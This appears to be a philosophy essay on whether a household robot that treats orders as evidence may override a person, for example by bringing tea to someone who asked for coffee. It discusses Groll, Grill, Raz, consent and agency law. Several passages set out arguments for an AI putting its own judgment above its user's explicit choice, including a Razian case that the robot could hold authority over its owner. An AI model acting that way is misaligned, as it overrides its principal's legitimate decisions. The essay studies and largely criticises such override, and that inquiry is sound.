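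Sometimes a robot can't stop to explain. If someone reaches for a pan handle without knowing it is scorching hot, knocking their hand away is much like seizing the traveller. But few orders to a household robot are like that, because the robot carries out the order itself and can usually take a few seconds to say something first.

### Two opposite readings of the same orders

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot knows what kind of mistake the person is making. In practice it has to infer this from behavior. The 2017 model from Milli and colleagues does so by treating every order as a true preference plus random noise, though they acknowledge that people aren't really like this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise the deeper problem that no amount of behavior is enough to distinguish a person's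 preferences from their errors.

They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores what the person wants. The planner turns the reward into behavior, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A robot sees only the behavior, π, and has to find a planner and a reward for which p(R) = π. But for any reward and any behavior, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behavior regardless.

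The coffee drinker gives a small example. Suppose that someone orders coffee 73% of the time and tea the rest. At least three readings fit these orders equally well:

| Reading | Value of coffee | Value of tea | β | Chance of ordering coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, and usually orders what they like | 2 | 0 | 2 | 73% |
| Likes tea, and usually orders what they like less | 0 | 2 | −2 | 73% |
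| Has no preference, and orders from habit | 0 | 0 | none | 73% |

The second reading flips the sign of both the preference and β, the measure of error in the noise model. Every order is exactly as likely on this reading as on the first, so even a thousand orders would leave the robot's odds between the two unchanged. Observing the person in new situations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, and flipping both signs changes none of that behavior.

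Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot can't rule out the second reading, however absurd it seems, by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, a reading and its mirror image are about equally complex, because flipping two signs takes very little extra code.

The simplest interpretations of a person's behavior are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, in which case the robot should obey every order.

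The reading that most of us would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to spell out each bias in detail. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We don't learn these from observation alone.

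In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She stays in. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. These motives are opposites, but either would explain her choice. A friend of Alice's could probably tell which it was, but only by relying on many assumptions about people.

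This result may do little damage to the defence of the robot. No designer is going to build a robot on the assumption that people order whatever they like least, and the assumption that β is positive seems hard to deny. The result also leaves room for inference once a designer has made some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann speak well of a method that starts by treating people as noisily rational and then adjusts for their systematic errors.

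The readings of a person's orders that matter for paternalism are the plausible ones. One person may love coffee and accept the bad nights, while another would rather sleep but always gives in to coffee when tired. Both could give a robot identical orders, so the robot would need some basis other than the orders themselves to call the second person's mistaken.

Asking people what they value would help, and designers should do it, but it isn't a complete solution because an answer is more behavior to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. So when a designer says that the robot "only corrects mistakes", the designer has partly set the standard for what counts as a mistake.

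In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann address Milli and colleagues. They write that if a robot that best serves people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person, then by the same argument it would "take control away from an irrational human." Armstrong and Mindermann's formal definition of overriding a person's reward has no neutral default, so a robot even counts as overriding someone when it leaves them to make their own mistakes but could have made them more rational. They treat this as a gap in the mathematics, which doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

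### The inner rational agent

Economists have run into a similar problem. They traditionally measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, and they infer those preferences from people's choices. This works only if the choices are consistent, and experiments show that they often aren't.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Experimenters gave some students a mug and asked what they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. It seems irrational for the framing to matter this much, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

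In another experiment, closer to the coffee order, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple, even when the snacks would be delivered at the same time of day. The choices are again clearly inconsistent, but the data don't show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

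Many behavioral economists try to work out what someone would have chosen without errors in reasoning. Infante and colleagues object that this "preference purification" models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It treats the agent's consistent preferences as the person's own and attributes all errors to the shell. Infante and colleagues see no psychological basis for such an agent and argue that the economists merely assume its rationality.

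The 2017 model of the coffee drinker has the same structure. The weights θ correspond to the inner agent, and β corresponds to the shell. If someone wants coffee at five o'clock and wishes at midnight that they had chosen tea, then in the model one of these must be the real preference and the other must be noise. It is at least as natural to say that they want different things at different times.

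Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake. Everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, so the options have an objective ranking. Misspeaking an order and taking coffee from the wrong tin are uncontroversial mistakes of the same kind, but there is no such ranking for the trade-off between a pleasant afternoon and a good night's sleep.

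They also point out that interference looks less paternalistic when the choice is called a mistake. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is openly paternalistic, and the child's wish for chocolate is a real desire for a real pleasure. A policymaker who can describe an adult's choice as an error looks less like a guardian, and so does a robot that brings tea if the person's order can be described the same way.

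### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein give the best-known reply in their book *Nudge*, which defends what they call libertarian paternalism. They propose to influence people's choices without removing any options, for instance by putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. They aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard meant to keep the planner's own values out of the decision.

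Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, separates three kinds of cases to which this standard applies. In the first, people already have clear preferences and need help acting on them. In the second, they have a problem with self-control. In the third, they would be content with any of several outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer.

The standard is most useful in the first kind of case and gives little guidance in the last. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes an exchange about Thomas, a patient who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor steers him. If his later judgment is the test, any nudge that changes his mind makes him better off as judged by himself. The alternative is to appeal to his latent preference, but Sugden thinks there is no psychological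 basis for assuming he has one.

*Better off, as judged by themselves* (Sugden 2017), a reply to a Sunstein paper with nearly the same title, argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had stuck to one.

A robot could easily make the same mistake. Someone who orders coffee and gets tea may well be content with it an hour later. A designer might record this as a successful correction, even though the person might have been just as content with the coffee, in which case their contentment is no evidence that the order was wrong.

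Bringing tea to someone who asked for coffee isn't a nudge. As Dworkin explains, libertarian paternalism counts as libertarian because people can still easily choose the alternative. A robot that brings tea whenever someone asks for "a drink" has set a default, like an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Someone who says "coffee" has opted out, so bringing them tea anyway is like enrolling an employee who has returned the opt-out form.

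The robot could still nudge the person before it receives an order, by offering tea first or mentioning last night's sleep. That would leave the choice with the person, but one problem with some nudges is that people don't notice their influence. Dworkin describes an office where people paid for their coffee more often after a painting of a pair of eyes was hung above the coffee machine. Most of those asked hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. But Dworkin also cites a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew why it was there.

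Defenders of purified preferences have also tried to do without the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that we can ask whether a person's preferences fit together, which it calls structural rationality, without assuming that the person has a flawless reasoner inside. That seems to answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't settle whether someone whose preferences conflict should give up the coffee or the good night's sleep.

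Someone can also believe in purified preferences without thinking that anyone may act on them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports using them to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people towards them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. So even if a robot accurately estimates what someone would want on reflection, giving it to them may still need a separate justification.

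### Respect for choices and for preferences

Sugden thinks that public policy should respect people's choices whether or not they match any consistent preferences, while Thaler and Sunstein often write as if the preferences are what matter. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that we owe respect to both choices and preferences, because a person is partly someone who acts and partly someone who reflects on what would be best.

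Grill argues that a choice matters in itself. If someone picks one of two identical hummus wraps in a cafeteria and a colleague swaps it for the other, the swap is disrespectful even though it goes against no preference. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, the colleague has good reason to step in, but Grill thinks it would still be somewhat disrespectful just to replace it with a hummus one. So even when a person has made a mistake, the robot has a small reason to speak up before it swaps the drinks.

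Grill therefore thinks Mill was too quick to say that stopping the traveller involves no real infringement. The traveller did choose to cross, and that choice counts for something, but it is outweighed by his many preferences that depend on his staying alive.

Grill gives priority to preferences that are informed and coherent, which he calls "true" preferences. Preferences are coherent if the world could satisfy all of them together. When two conflict, Grill drops the less intense one, meaning the one the person would give up less for. Only preferences that the decision would affect need to be coherent. Grill avoids asking what someone would want if they were perfectly rational and knew everything, because the answer might describe a very different person.

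A second traveller shows why the priority matters. He believes that crossing the unsafe bridge is the only way to save his family, and he would gladly risk his life for them. He doesn't know that nothing can save them. His current preferences favour letting him cross. But his preference for saving his family can't be satisfied, so it isn't a true preference, and his remaining preferences favour stopping him.

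In a household version, someone orders coffee to stay awake for a night train, but the robot knows the railway has cancelled the train. The robot clearly has something useful to say.

The same test is more troubling when applied to religious beliefs. Grill considers a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion, partly in the hope of living forever in a future paradise on Earth. Grill holds that this hope cannot be satisfied, and concludes that doctors have some reason to give the transfusion against the patient's choice. The patient's choice and actual preferences also count, and may well outweigh that reason. But whoever applies the test has to decide which of another person's beliefs are false. That is easy enough when the belief is about a cancelled train, but few people would want a household robot to judge their religious beliefs.

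On Grill's view, the robot could be justified in overriding the coffee order. Suppose that the person would pay $5 to have coffee now and $7 to sleep well tonight, and that coffee at this hour would ruin the night. Together, these preferences favour tea by $2. The informed and coherent set of preferences favours tea more strongly, because it drops the preference for coffee and keeps the full $7 preference for sleep. Only the person's choice favours coffee. Grill thinks that a choice deserves more respect the more central it is to someone's life, and an afternoon drink is not very central to most people's lives.

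It would come out ahead less often than in the 2017 model, though, since the choice now counts as a reason apart from anything it reveals about preferences. Grill also thinks that defeated reasons don't disappear, so the person loses something even when bringing tea is justified. How much a choice should weigh against a preference is a matter of judgment, and Grill doubts that there is a principled answer. The robot would also need the $5 and $7 figures, which it can't get from a record of orders for free drinks.

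Grill would prefer to avoid the conflict by bringing choices and preferences into line. A robot that can talk can easily try this by telling the person that the coffee will probably keep them awake. Someone who had forgotten the time can then change the order without being overridden. If they ask for the coffee again, the robot has learned that the choice was informed, and probably that it had overestimated how much they care about sleep. It could then justify bringing tea only by relying on a view of their preferences that they have just heard and rejected.

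## Does a robot that treats orders as evidence respect the person who gives them?

Suppose the person hears that coffee will probably keep them awake and asks for it again, and the second request shifts the robot's estimate enough that it brings the coffee. Since they got the coffee because they asked for it, it seems they can no longer complain that the robot ignored their authority.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that someone whose orders are treated as evidence may still have a complaint, because one can do what a person wants, and do it because they want it, without respecting their will. Groll's cases come from a hospital and a workplace, and none involves a robot.

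### Bob and Carl

Bob is in hospital after a stroke and needs a surgically placed feeding tube to survive. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth it. Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly, but he isn't competent to decide. He is confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and doesn't understand the risks and benefits. He has never been competent, so he has left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him.

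Suppose neither man gets the tube. Bob's doctor doesn't operate because Bob said no. Carl's surrogate thinks the tube would be best for Carl, leaving his wishes aside, but decides against it because he so clearly doesn't want it. The doctor and the surrogate could both explain their decisions by saying that the patient needs the tube but insists he doesn't want it.

The two refusals matter for different reasons, though. Carl's matters as part of his own good. Forcing surgery on him could harm him more than the tube would help him. Groll thinks getting his way may also be good for Carl in itself, because someone who isn't competent to make medical decisions can still have a view of how their life should go. The surrogate weighs these considerations against the benefits of the tube. In this example they outweigh the benefits, so Carl's will is what Groll calls substantially decisive.

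Bob's refusal is in effect an order that only he has the authority to give. It settles the matter by making his own good irrelevant to what the doctor should do. She can still think he is wrong and try to persuade him, but she can't give his refusal less weight on the grounds that it will be bad for him.

In a slightly different version of Bob's case, the doctor considers what would be best for him, gives his wishes a great deal of weight, and concludes that he is better off without the surgery. She tells him that she has decided against it because he doesn't want it. Bob has the outcome he wanted, and his wishes produced it, but he has good reason to be annoyed, because the decision was not hers to make.

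Groll bases his test for paternalism, the decisive reason criterion, on this. Under this test, a person acts paternalistically when they act for someone else's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. Most definitions instead require an act against the person's will, so under them Bob's second doctor does not act paternalistically.

They also have trouble explaining why Sabina can be paternalistic when she secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debt. If Ernest has never thought about such a thing, she isn't acting against his will, and he might even love her to do it. But if she never considers what he wants, her attitude is still paternalistic, even if she happens to do what he would have asked for.

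### Demands and evidence

The idea that some reasons exclude others comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that, for Raz, a command from a legitimate authority creates two reasons at once. One is a reason to do what the command requires. The other is an "exclusionary" reason, a reason not to act on considerations that would otherwise count against doing it. Such a command therefore excludes some opposing considerations instead of being weighed against them.

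Raz thinks we can explain authority by something more basic, the reasons that people already have. Stephen Darwall, whom Groll also draws on, thinks a demand excludes other reasons only if the person making it already had the authority to make it. Groll's distinction doesn't depend on which of them is right.

On Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes in his later paper on rights, paternalists substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's on a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because they regard their own as in some respect better. They need not aim at the person's welfare, and an omission can be paternalistic. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay 2024) repeats one of Shiffrin's examples, in which someone refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because the friend asks for help too often and ought to learn carpentry.

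Groll's contrast between demands and claims is the part of the argument most useful for thinking about the robot. An expert's assurance that a claim is true matters only as evidence, and better evidence defeats it. If you know the claim is false, the assurance gives you no reason to believe it. But a demand can give you a reason to comply even when you know that complying will do no good.

In the 2017 model, the robot treats an order, such as "coffee," as testimony about what would be best for the person giving it. It has no way to register that the person was telling it what to do.

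This puts the robot in a different position even from Bob's second doctor. She at least counted getting his way as something of value to Bob. The bare model gives no value to getting one's way, so the order isn't even substantially decisive in Groll's sense. There are then three different roles an order for coffee can play, and the robot may bring coffee in all of them:

| Role of the order | Why the robot brings coffee | What would make it bring tea for the person's good |
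|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Coffee is probably the drink they would like most | Strong enough evidence that they would like tea more |
| Substantially decisive | Getting their way is worth more to them than the lost sleep | A large enough loss of sleep |
| Structurally decisive | They ordered it | Nothing, while they are competent to decide |

A designer who adds a reward for following orders moves the robot from the first row to the second. (Whether a large enough reward would produce the same behaviour as the third row is a separate question.)

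### The robot that always obeys

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot obeys every order from a person who never errs. Under Groll's distinction, though, this robot obeys for the wrong reason. It follows each order because the order is perfect evidence of what is best for the person, and it would stop if it came to think the evidence was imperfect. By the decisive reason criterion, it acts paternalistically even though it never disobeys. Groll doesn't say this about robots, and the step from doctors to machines can be challenged, but it is hard to see what in the criterion would rule it out.

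The theorem also assumes that the robot knows the person never errs, so the complaint is about more than motives. If the robot wrongly takes a perfectly rational person to be error-prone, it may bring them tea when they really do want coffee. Whether the robot follows an order therefore depends on its opinion of the person who gave it. Once Bob is clearly competent, however, his refusal stands whatever his doctor thinks of his judgment.

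Much of the robot's ordinary agreement with people is no better than Sabina's. In the coffee example, the robot brings tea on the first order whatever the person says, so its choice matches the order only by luck.

Barclay uses Groll's distinction to separate two ways of helping people with cognitive disabilities make decisions. In the first, a surrogate decides for the person. Surrogates once tended to ignore the person's wishes, but British and Australian laws now direct them to find out those wishes and give them weight, and some surrogates try to make the choice the person would have made without the incapacity. In the second, supported decision-making, others explain the options and risks and help the person put a decision into words. Once the person has decided, the helpers "have no decision to make."

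A robot in an assistance game is close to an ideal surrogate because it works hard to find out what the person wants and has no interests of its own. Carl needs such a surrogate, but most people who buy a household robot are in Bob's position. They need something more like a supporter, which would mention the bad night's sleep and then bring whatever they chose.

### Authority or sound judgment?

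The decisive reason criterion identifies paternalism but doesn't determine when it is wrong. Carl's surrogate is paternalistic by this test, and is right to be. Groll first considers what he calls the authority account, on which paternalism is unjustified when the other person's will has authority over the matter. Bob's will has that authority and Carl's doesn't, so the account gives the right answer in both cases.

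Two examples raise a problem for Groll's test. Eleanor wants to ban trans fats from her staff cafeteria, purely for her employees' good. When she surveys them, they all object, though without particularly good reasons, and she imposes the ban anyway. Many people would think this wrong, though they wouldn't mind if she had done it to cut costs. Zella's employees petition her for the same ban because it would be good for them, and she agrees that it would be and introduces it. She gives their wishes decisive weight but doesn't think she needs their permission, so she too is paternalistic by Groll's test, yet hardly anyone would object to what she does.

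The authority account implies the same verdict on both employers. If competent adults have authority over anything that others do solely for their good, Zella and Eleanor are equally in the wrong; otherwise, neither is. Groll admits that someone could accept the first result and criticise Zella for acting as a benevolent overseer, but he prefers to keep the original verdict that only Eleanor is in the wrong and change the account.

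On Groll's sound judgment account, paternalism towards someone with an intact will is impermissible when it rests partly on the belief that they are likely to fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgment. Eleanor, unlike Zella, thinks her employees' judgment needs hers as a check. Carl's surrogate escapes the charge because Carl lacks the capacity and so can't fail to exercise it. Groll isn't sure whether this account should replace or supplement the authority account, which he concedes is more intuitive when someone clearly has a right to decide, as Bob does.

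The move matters for the robot because the accounts differ on the person who never errs. On the authority account, a robot that obeys this person only because their orders are evidence still wrongs them, since it gives their authority no weight. On the sound judgment account it probably doesn't, because it treats their judgment as flawless and so is more like Zella than Eleanor. The claim that perfect obedience can be disrespectful therefore depends on accepting something like a right to decide, which makes it weaker than it first appears.

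But nobody is perfectly rational, and the sound judgment account counts more strongly against the robot when people are not. In the model, β is an estimate of how often people who could order well will fail to. Every override depends on that estimate, because a robot that set β at zero would never override anyone. A robot with β = 2 that brings coffee on the third request has been checking the person's judgment all along. If a robot can have attitudes, this is a very clear example of the attitude that Groll thinks makes paternalism wrong.

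### A machine without attitudes

If paternalism is wrong because it insults people, a robot may be unable to commit that wrong. It doesn't look down on anyone, and an estimate of how often people err isn't contempt.

A robot has no attitudes, but its designers can still disrespect the people who give it orders. Barclay recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that people who use some arguments for compulsory social insurance are in effect telling citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives. An insurance scheme has no attitudes either, but people's reasons for adopting it can be insulting. Likewise, a designer who sets β at 2 assumes that customers will ask for the worse of two drinks more than a quarter of the time, and sells them a machine that acts on that assumption.

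This reply works only up to a point. The designer has never met the person ordering coffee, and believing that people in general make mistakes is not much of an insult. The insult would be more personal if the robot estimated a separate β for each member of the household and obeyed some of them more readily than others.

A better reply is that insult may not be the basic wrong in paternalism. Cholbi holds that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their rational agency, not the other way round. He also compares it to cruelty, which can be unintentional even though we explain it by pointing to people who mean to hurt others. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* argues that paternalistic policies seem insulting under much the same conditions as they infringe autonomy, and that autonomy better explains why we care. If so, a robot can wrong people by infringing their autonomy,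 even if it doesn't think ill of them.

*On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul 2022) reaches a similar conclusion while criticising Groll's later view that acting only or mainly for competent adults' good, without their authorisation, wrongs them. In Sheintul's example, Amy gives her co-worker Sam a book for his birthday. If Sam enjoys reading, Amy owes him no apology, even though she acted mainly for his good and he never authorised it. If he has asked her not to give him a book and she does it anyway to improve him, she wrongs him, because she takes over a decision that was his. A giver who doesn't care whether the gift is welcome shows at most a bad character.

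That fits the robot well. A robot in an assistance game never acts for any reason except the person's good, so on Groll's later view even an unrequested cup of tea needs at least implicit authorisation. On Sheintul's view the unrequested tea is harmless, and the problem starts when the robot brings tea to someone who has asked for coffee. (Sheintul doesn't commit to the existence of a right against being taken over, and argues only that it explains the wrong better than Groll's right does.)

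Defending a robot on the grounds that it has no attitudes also rules out an excuse available to human paternalists. Fox (2019) denies that paternalism carries any special insult beyond a general lack of respect, and argues that paternalists must act out of care for the person. This care softens the insult and partly excuses their mistakes. If robots have no attitudes, they don't care about anyone, so a robot that wrongly withholds someone's coffee lacks the excuse that a worried friend would have.

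### What difference do the grounds make?

Since Bob doesn't want the tube and doesn't get it, someone might reasonably ask what more he could want from his doctor. They might also ask why a designer should care why a robot brings coffee, as long as it does.

A robot's reason for obeying matters partly because it affects whether the robot will obey next time. The doctor who weighs Bob's refusal against Bob's good may decide differently if the prognosis changes, so Bob will have to win the argument again each time. A robot that obeys because of the evidence will stop obeying when the evidence shifts, perhaps because of something the person never knew it had recorded. Anyone who wants to rely on their orders being followed therefore has a practical reason to care how the robot treats orders.

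If we could be sure the robot would always bring the coffee, the only remaining difference would be its reason for obeying. Bob's annoyance suggests that the reason still matters somewhat, but I doubt many people would give up much to have a robot obey them for the right one.

A tougher version of the objection concerns cases where the outcomes differ. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, changes Mill's bridge example so that ignorance and panic no longer justify stopping the person. The person crossing is calm, mature, attentive and well informed, and wants to live. We have the same information but have thought harder about how much weight the bridge will bear, and we firmly believe that it will collapse. The choice to cross is about as voluntary as real choices get, but it rests on a small miscalculation. Grill thinks we should obviously stop them, and that any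 principle requiring us to disregard their good is mistaken.

It is hard to disagree when the alternative is almost certain death. Groll can accept some of this, since he holds only that paternalism is presumptively impermissible. He also leaves open why it should be wrong to step in when the paternalist correctly believes that the other person is about to choose badly. He calls this a hard question and thinks answering it would require an account of why autonomy is valuable, which he doesn't offer. So Groll's argument shows that the robot leaves something out, but not how much that omission matters compared with a good night's sleep. The bridge case gives the robot little support either, because a cup of coffee does far less harm than a fatal fall.

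### Could the robot have the authority?

The robot's defenders can also try to turn Raz against Groll. Raz's theory is meant to solve what Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes as the problem of how subjecting one's will to another's could be justified. His answer, known as the service conception, is that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Kirby sets out three conditions:

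- People would act more in line with the reasons they already have if they tried to follow the authority than if they didn't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).
- The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to those people (the dependence thesis).

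An assistance robot seems to do well on this test. It meets the third condition by design, because its only reward is the person's reward. On the first condition, the robot that infers in the coffee example earns an average of 1.80 on the first order, against 1.46 for the robot that obeys. If those numbers are right, perhaps the robot should give the orders instead of the person.

This might be a reason to doubt Raz. Darwall objects that someone can pass the test without having authority, and a friend who knows more about sleep than I do seems to have no right to send me to bed. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the common charge that the service conception justifies too much. It defends Raz against the claim that he sets no limits on what an authority may rule on, but takes more seriously Scott Hershovitz's complaint that the normal justification thesis fails to rule out rational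 and expert dictators. A robot with an excellent model of its owner would be a dictator of this kind over one person.

But Raz's own theory doesn't clearly support the robot. The normal justification thesis is about people who try to follow someone's directives because they will do better that way, as drivers do when they take a satnav's route without checking the map. The robot that brings tea issues no directive. It just doesn't do what the person said. Even if the person ought to take its advice about coffee, that doesn't by itself show that the robot may act as though they had.

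Raz also writes that "to exist authorities must be knowable", which seems to mean that people must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority meets the conditions. Someone who follows an authority on this basis is still relying on their own judgment, because they used it to decide whom to follow. The coffee drinker who has heard the robot's advice and rejected it has made no such judgment. Kirby argues, however, that Raz isn't consistent about this. Other parts of his work suggest that a government can have authority over citizens with false beliefs about what is good, and a robot's defender could appeal to those parts.

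The remaining condition, independence, exempts matters that people had better decide for themselves. Raz has in mind the way people partly create their own lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. This would keep a robot out of its owner's marriage and career, but it isn't obvious that it protects the choice to have a drink at five o'clock. On Raz's theory, the robot's claim to authority is strongest over small everyday choices considered one at a time. But a person whose robot made all of these choices would lose a good deal of control over their life, so the condition seems better suited to judging the whole arrangement than each choice.

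### The jump at the threshold

Even those who agree that Bob's will is structurally decisive have to say where Bob ends and Carl begins. Grill argues that no answer is satisfactory. He describes the anti-paternalism of Joel Feinberg, its most uncompromising defender, as a doctrine of invalidation. When a choice is voluntary enough, the fact that interfering would be good for the person isn't merely outweighed. It stops counting at all. (Harm to other people still counts, so invalidation is narrower than a flat ban on interfering.)

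Invalidation is all or nothing, even though voluntariness comes in degrees. Grill considers someone attempting suicide. If their choice is just below the threshold of voluntariness, the value of saving their life counts in full, and stopping them is overwhelmingly justified. If it is just above, that value counts for nothing and stopping them is clearly wrong, so a little more information or a slightly clearer head could reverse the verdict.

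The same thing would happen in a robot. Suppose a designer scores the voluntariness of each order from 0 to 1, makes orders structurally decisive at 0.8 or above, and sets the penalty for interfering at 0.3. As in the earlier example, bringing tea instead of coffee is worth 1.07 to the person. At a voluntariness score of 0.79, tea rates 0.77 higher than coffee. At 0.81 it rates 0.30 lower, although almost nothing about the person has changed.

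Grill accepts thresholds for action, since a person deciding whether to walk over a bridge has to treat it as safe enough or not. He objects to the size of the jump in the reasons. He recommends that anti-paternalists replace it with a sliding scale, on which the person's good counts for less the more voluntary the choice is. If the robot counted a fifth of the benefit at a score of 0.8, and more as the score fell, the reasons for tea would fall short by 0.08 at 0.79 and by 0.10 at 0.81. The robot would switch to tea at around 0.72, where the reasons are almost balanced.

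This removes the jump but sacrifices what Groll wanted to protect. On the sliding scale, an order is structurally decisive only if it is perfectly voluntary. Few orders are, so the robot would still weigh the rest against other considerations.

Feinberg raises the threshold for voluntariness when more is at risk. A robot that followed him would readily accept orders for coffee and question people more about the decisions that matter most, which is roughly the reverse of Raz's exception. Grill objects that Feinberg would have to demand much less voluntariness for a game of Russian roulette among five people than for a carefully considered suicide, because the game is only a fifth as dangerous.

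Grill also asks why invalidation should protect only people above the line. Freedom matters to a thirteen-year-old too, and parents weigh it against the child's welfare. If weighing is an acceptable way to respect a teenager's freedom, it isn't clear why respecting an adult's freedom requires a different kind of treatment.

The most natural reply is that authority is a status, like owning a house or having a vote, and that statuses have sharp cutoffs. Someone a day short of voting age can't vote, even though they will be no wiser tomorrow. Grill anticipates this reply and thinks it reverses the proper order, because a moral principle ought to tell us where the law should draw the line. Barclay reports that many disability scholars and advocates think nearly everyone, including people like Carl, could make their own decisions with enough support. If they are right, the line should move and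 far fewer people belong on Carl's side of it, but the jump in authority remains for those who do.

However, Grill's arguments apply to what he calls the ideal or abstract level. He accepts that there are often practical reasons to disregard a consideration, such as poor information, the risk of mistakes or a sensible division of responsibility. All of these reasons apply to a household robot that can't tell a slip of the tongue from an unusual taste. Its designer could agree with all of Grill's arguments and still build it to disregard a competent owner's good once the owner has decided. But this robot would obey because its judgment is poor, rather than because the decision belongs to its owner, so its reason for obeying would weaken as its model of the owner improved.

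## Can the person's consent make overriding acceptable?

If the choice of drink belongs to the person, they can presumably hand it over to the robot. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the other person has not consented to it, so someone who asks the robot to keep them off coffee has little reason to call it paternalistic for doing so. A defender of the robot could therefore accept everything Groll says about authority and try to identify when the person gave permission.

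In Milli and colleagues' 2017 model, the person and the robot share a reward, but the person never agrees to be overridden. A shared goal doesn't amount to consent. Even when a surgeon and a patient both want the patient to recover, the surgeon still needs permission to operate.

Letting the person say "you may overrule me" wouldn't be enough, because the robot would treat those words as more evidence of what they prefer. Consent normally works differently. Van Oosterum discusses the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who describes it as a moral power, the ability to change what other people are permitted to do. A patient's consent to surgery permits what would otherwise be an assault, whether or not the surgery turns out to be good for them.

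### Buying a robot and giving it permission

The most obvious form of consent is buying the robot and switching it on. Kühler doubts whether general consent to a system covers each thing it does. A similar issue arises in the law on human agents, who act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that consenting to such a relationship is different from being willing to be affected by every act the other party may commit.

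The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on agents, sets out what more specific consent requires. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as working for a competitor, but the agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a particular act or a type of act the principal could reasonably expect. These requirements seem reasonable for overrides too, even though bringing tea isn't disloyal. For example, a buyer who has never heard that the robot may swap their drinks hasn't consented to a swap.

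A manufacturer might try to get consent through its terms of service. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes some precedent for this. Auction houses act as agents for people selling art, but their contracts allow them to consult experts even if the seller explicitly objects. The contracts also let them cancel a sale if they believe in good faith that a wrong attribution could make them liable to the buyer. These powers protect the auction house, so a clause that let a company's robot overrule customers for their own good would need a different justification, and few customers would read the clause.

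Standing permission is a much better basis for overriding a command. Suppose the person says, "If I ask for coffee after four, bring decaf unless I tell you I mean it." A robot that follows this instruction isn't being paternalistic, because the person knows what it will do and when, and can still get regular coffee by saying they mean it.

The permission covers only what the person had in mind. It doesn't allow the robot to water down their wine, even if its model predicts they would benefit just as much. Cola is less clear, because it also contains caffeine and the person may not have thought of it. The robot should ask about cola the first time it comes up, because otherwise its own inferences would gradually widen the permission.

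### Consent that comes later, or never

A person whose command was overridden may later be glad of it. In Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972), a parent who restricts a child is in effect betting that the child will eventually see the restriction was wise. Dworkin calls this later approval future-oriented consent, and it explains why we think better of a parent who makes a child go to the dentist than of one who makes the child practise the parent's favourite sport.

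Later endorsement can show that an override turned out well, and it may settle any complaint about it. But it can't give the robot permission at the time, because the robot can only predict the endorsement, using the same model that recommended tea. *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, part of an old legal treatise, treats agents similarly. A principal who accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act releases the agent from responsibility for it, but is free to reject the transaction instead. An agent who expects to be released is still acting without permission.

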